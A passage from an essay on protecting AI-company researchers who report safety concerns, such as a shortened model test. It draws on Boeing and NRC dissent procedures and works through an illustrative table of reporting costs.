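The panel's evidence has some weaknesses, since it came mainly from interviews and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), including one to consider removing company supervisors from the annual review of these engineers.

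Separation can also make cooperation harder. Some Boeing employees hesitated to talk to their colleagues in the group about compliance, and heated conversations could look like interference. At an AI company, safety testers who rarely talk to the people training a model might learn about a problem later.

A separate reporting line wouldn't necessarily protect the researcher who questions the shortened test. If the test lead who shortened it is also in the safety organisation, the researcher still depends on that lead. A separate line mainly protects both of them from the executive who wants to launch the model.

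### Would the researcher now report?

Under the decision rule, a researcher reports if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. The numbers below are invented and are again in days' pay. Success is worth 100, and the effort of reporting costs 5.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of fear, that a researcher faces a 30% chance of retaliation and would lose 120 days' pay if it happened. Shared decisions on ratings and promotions reduce the chance to 22%, because the manager would have to persuade others. A right to change teams and a good reference from someone other than the manager reduce the loss to 90 days' pay.

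| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of success | Chance of retaliation | Loss from retaliation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager decides | 30% | 30% | 120 | 30 | 41 | Stay silent |
| Shared ratings and promotions | 30% | 22% | 120 | 30 | 31 | Stay silent |
| Right to transfer, other reference | 30% | 30% | 90 | 30 | 32 | Stay silent |
| All of these measures | 30% | 22% | 90 | 30 | 25 | Report |
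| All of these measures, but little hope | 4% | 22% | 90 | 4 | 25 | Stay silent |

In this example, the researcher reports only if the company makes both changes, which together lower the chance of success the researcher needs from 41% to about 25%. A researcher with only a 4% chance still stays silent, so the company would also need something like the NRC's panel or NASA's testing centre to make success more likely.

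This result is easily reversed. If a bad informal reference brought the loss back up to 120 days' pay, the expected cost would rise to 31 days' pay and the researcher would stay silent again. The same would happen if the extra meetings and paperwork raised the effort of reporting from 5 days' pay to 11.

### Delays for honest managers

Extra review takes time, and most managers aren't retaliating against anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission aimed to resolve formal dissents, which it calls differing professional opinions, within 135 business days (about six months), and didn't always meet that target. An AI company would probably release a disputed model long before then.

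*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes a workshop where former NRC commissioners, managers and staff discussed this problem. Participants thought the procedure was important for safety. The recommendations were to keep it, match the effort spent on each dispute to its safety significance, and settle more disputes without escalation. The workshop's organiser, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants the agency to license new reactors more efficiently, and most participants had been commissioners or managers. Former dissenters might have put more weight on protection and less on speed.

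In March 2026, the NRC changed its procedures and now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Objections to a decision still under review used to take 59 business days, and the target is now 11 to 15. The agency expects to save time by ranking each dispute by safety significance, checking whether it has already dealt with the issue, and letting the assigned staff work on nothing else. Two trials of the faster process for objections took an average of 7.5 business days.

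Two trials can't show whether the faster reviews are as thorough. A dispute over the shortened hacking test would also be hard to rank by significance, because the missing seven days of testing were supposed to show how dangerous the model was. An AI company could give such a report high priority until it had the results.

Still, the NRC's experience suggests that the total burden can be small. Staff used its two formal procedures at most about ten times a year, while the agency made thousands of decisions. Checking a researcher's rating should also take much less time than settling a technical dispute, and many companies already discuss ratings in calibration meetings. In an emergency, such as a suspected theft of model weights, a company could suspend the researcher's access immediately, keep paying them and review the case afterwards.

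### Reports from poor performers

An employee who expects a bad rating might report a weak safety concern to make themselves harder to fire. A review after the report would not stop a company with good records of their work from firing them. Cases are more difficult when the employee's work has only recently got worse, because a manager who had avoided an awkward conversation about it might have no dated notes or examples to show.

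The NRC has experience sorting such claims. According to its 2018 study, it received an average of 150 allegations a year of discrimination for raising safety concerns, mostly from workers and contractors at the plants and other businesses it regulates. It investigated about 40 a year. To justify an investigation, a person had to provide facts suggesting, among other things, that the people responsible knew about the concern and acted at least partly because of it. The agency closed some cases for not meeting this standard and sent others to mediation. The study doesn't give the number of dishonest claims.

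Staff seldom used the NRC's own procedures for dissent, so there is also little sign that poor performers were using them in large numbers. This is only weak reassurance for an AI company, because many of the agency's staff thought dissenting would hurt their careers. If a company made reporting safer, more people would probably try to use it as protection. The company could limit the cost by reviewing a proposed dismissal within a few weeks and letting it go ahead if the evidence supported it. An undeserving employee would then gain a few weeks' pay, and perhaps some equity that vested in the meantime.
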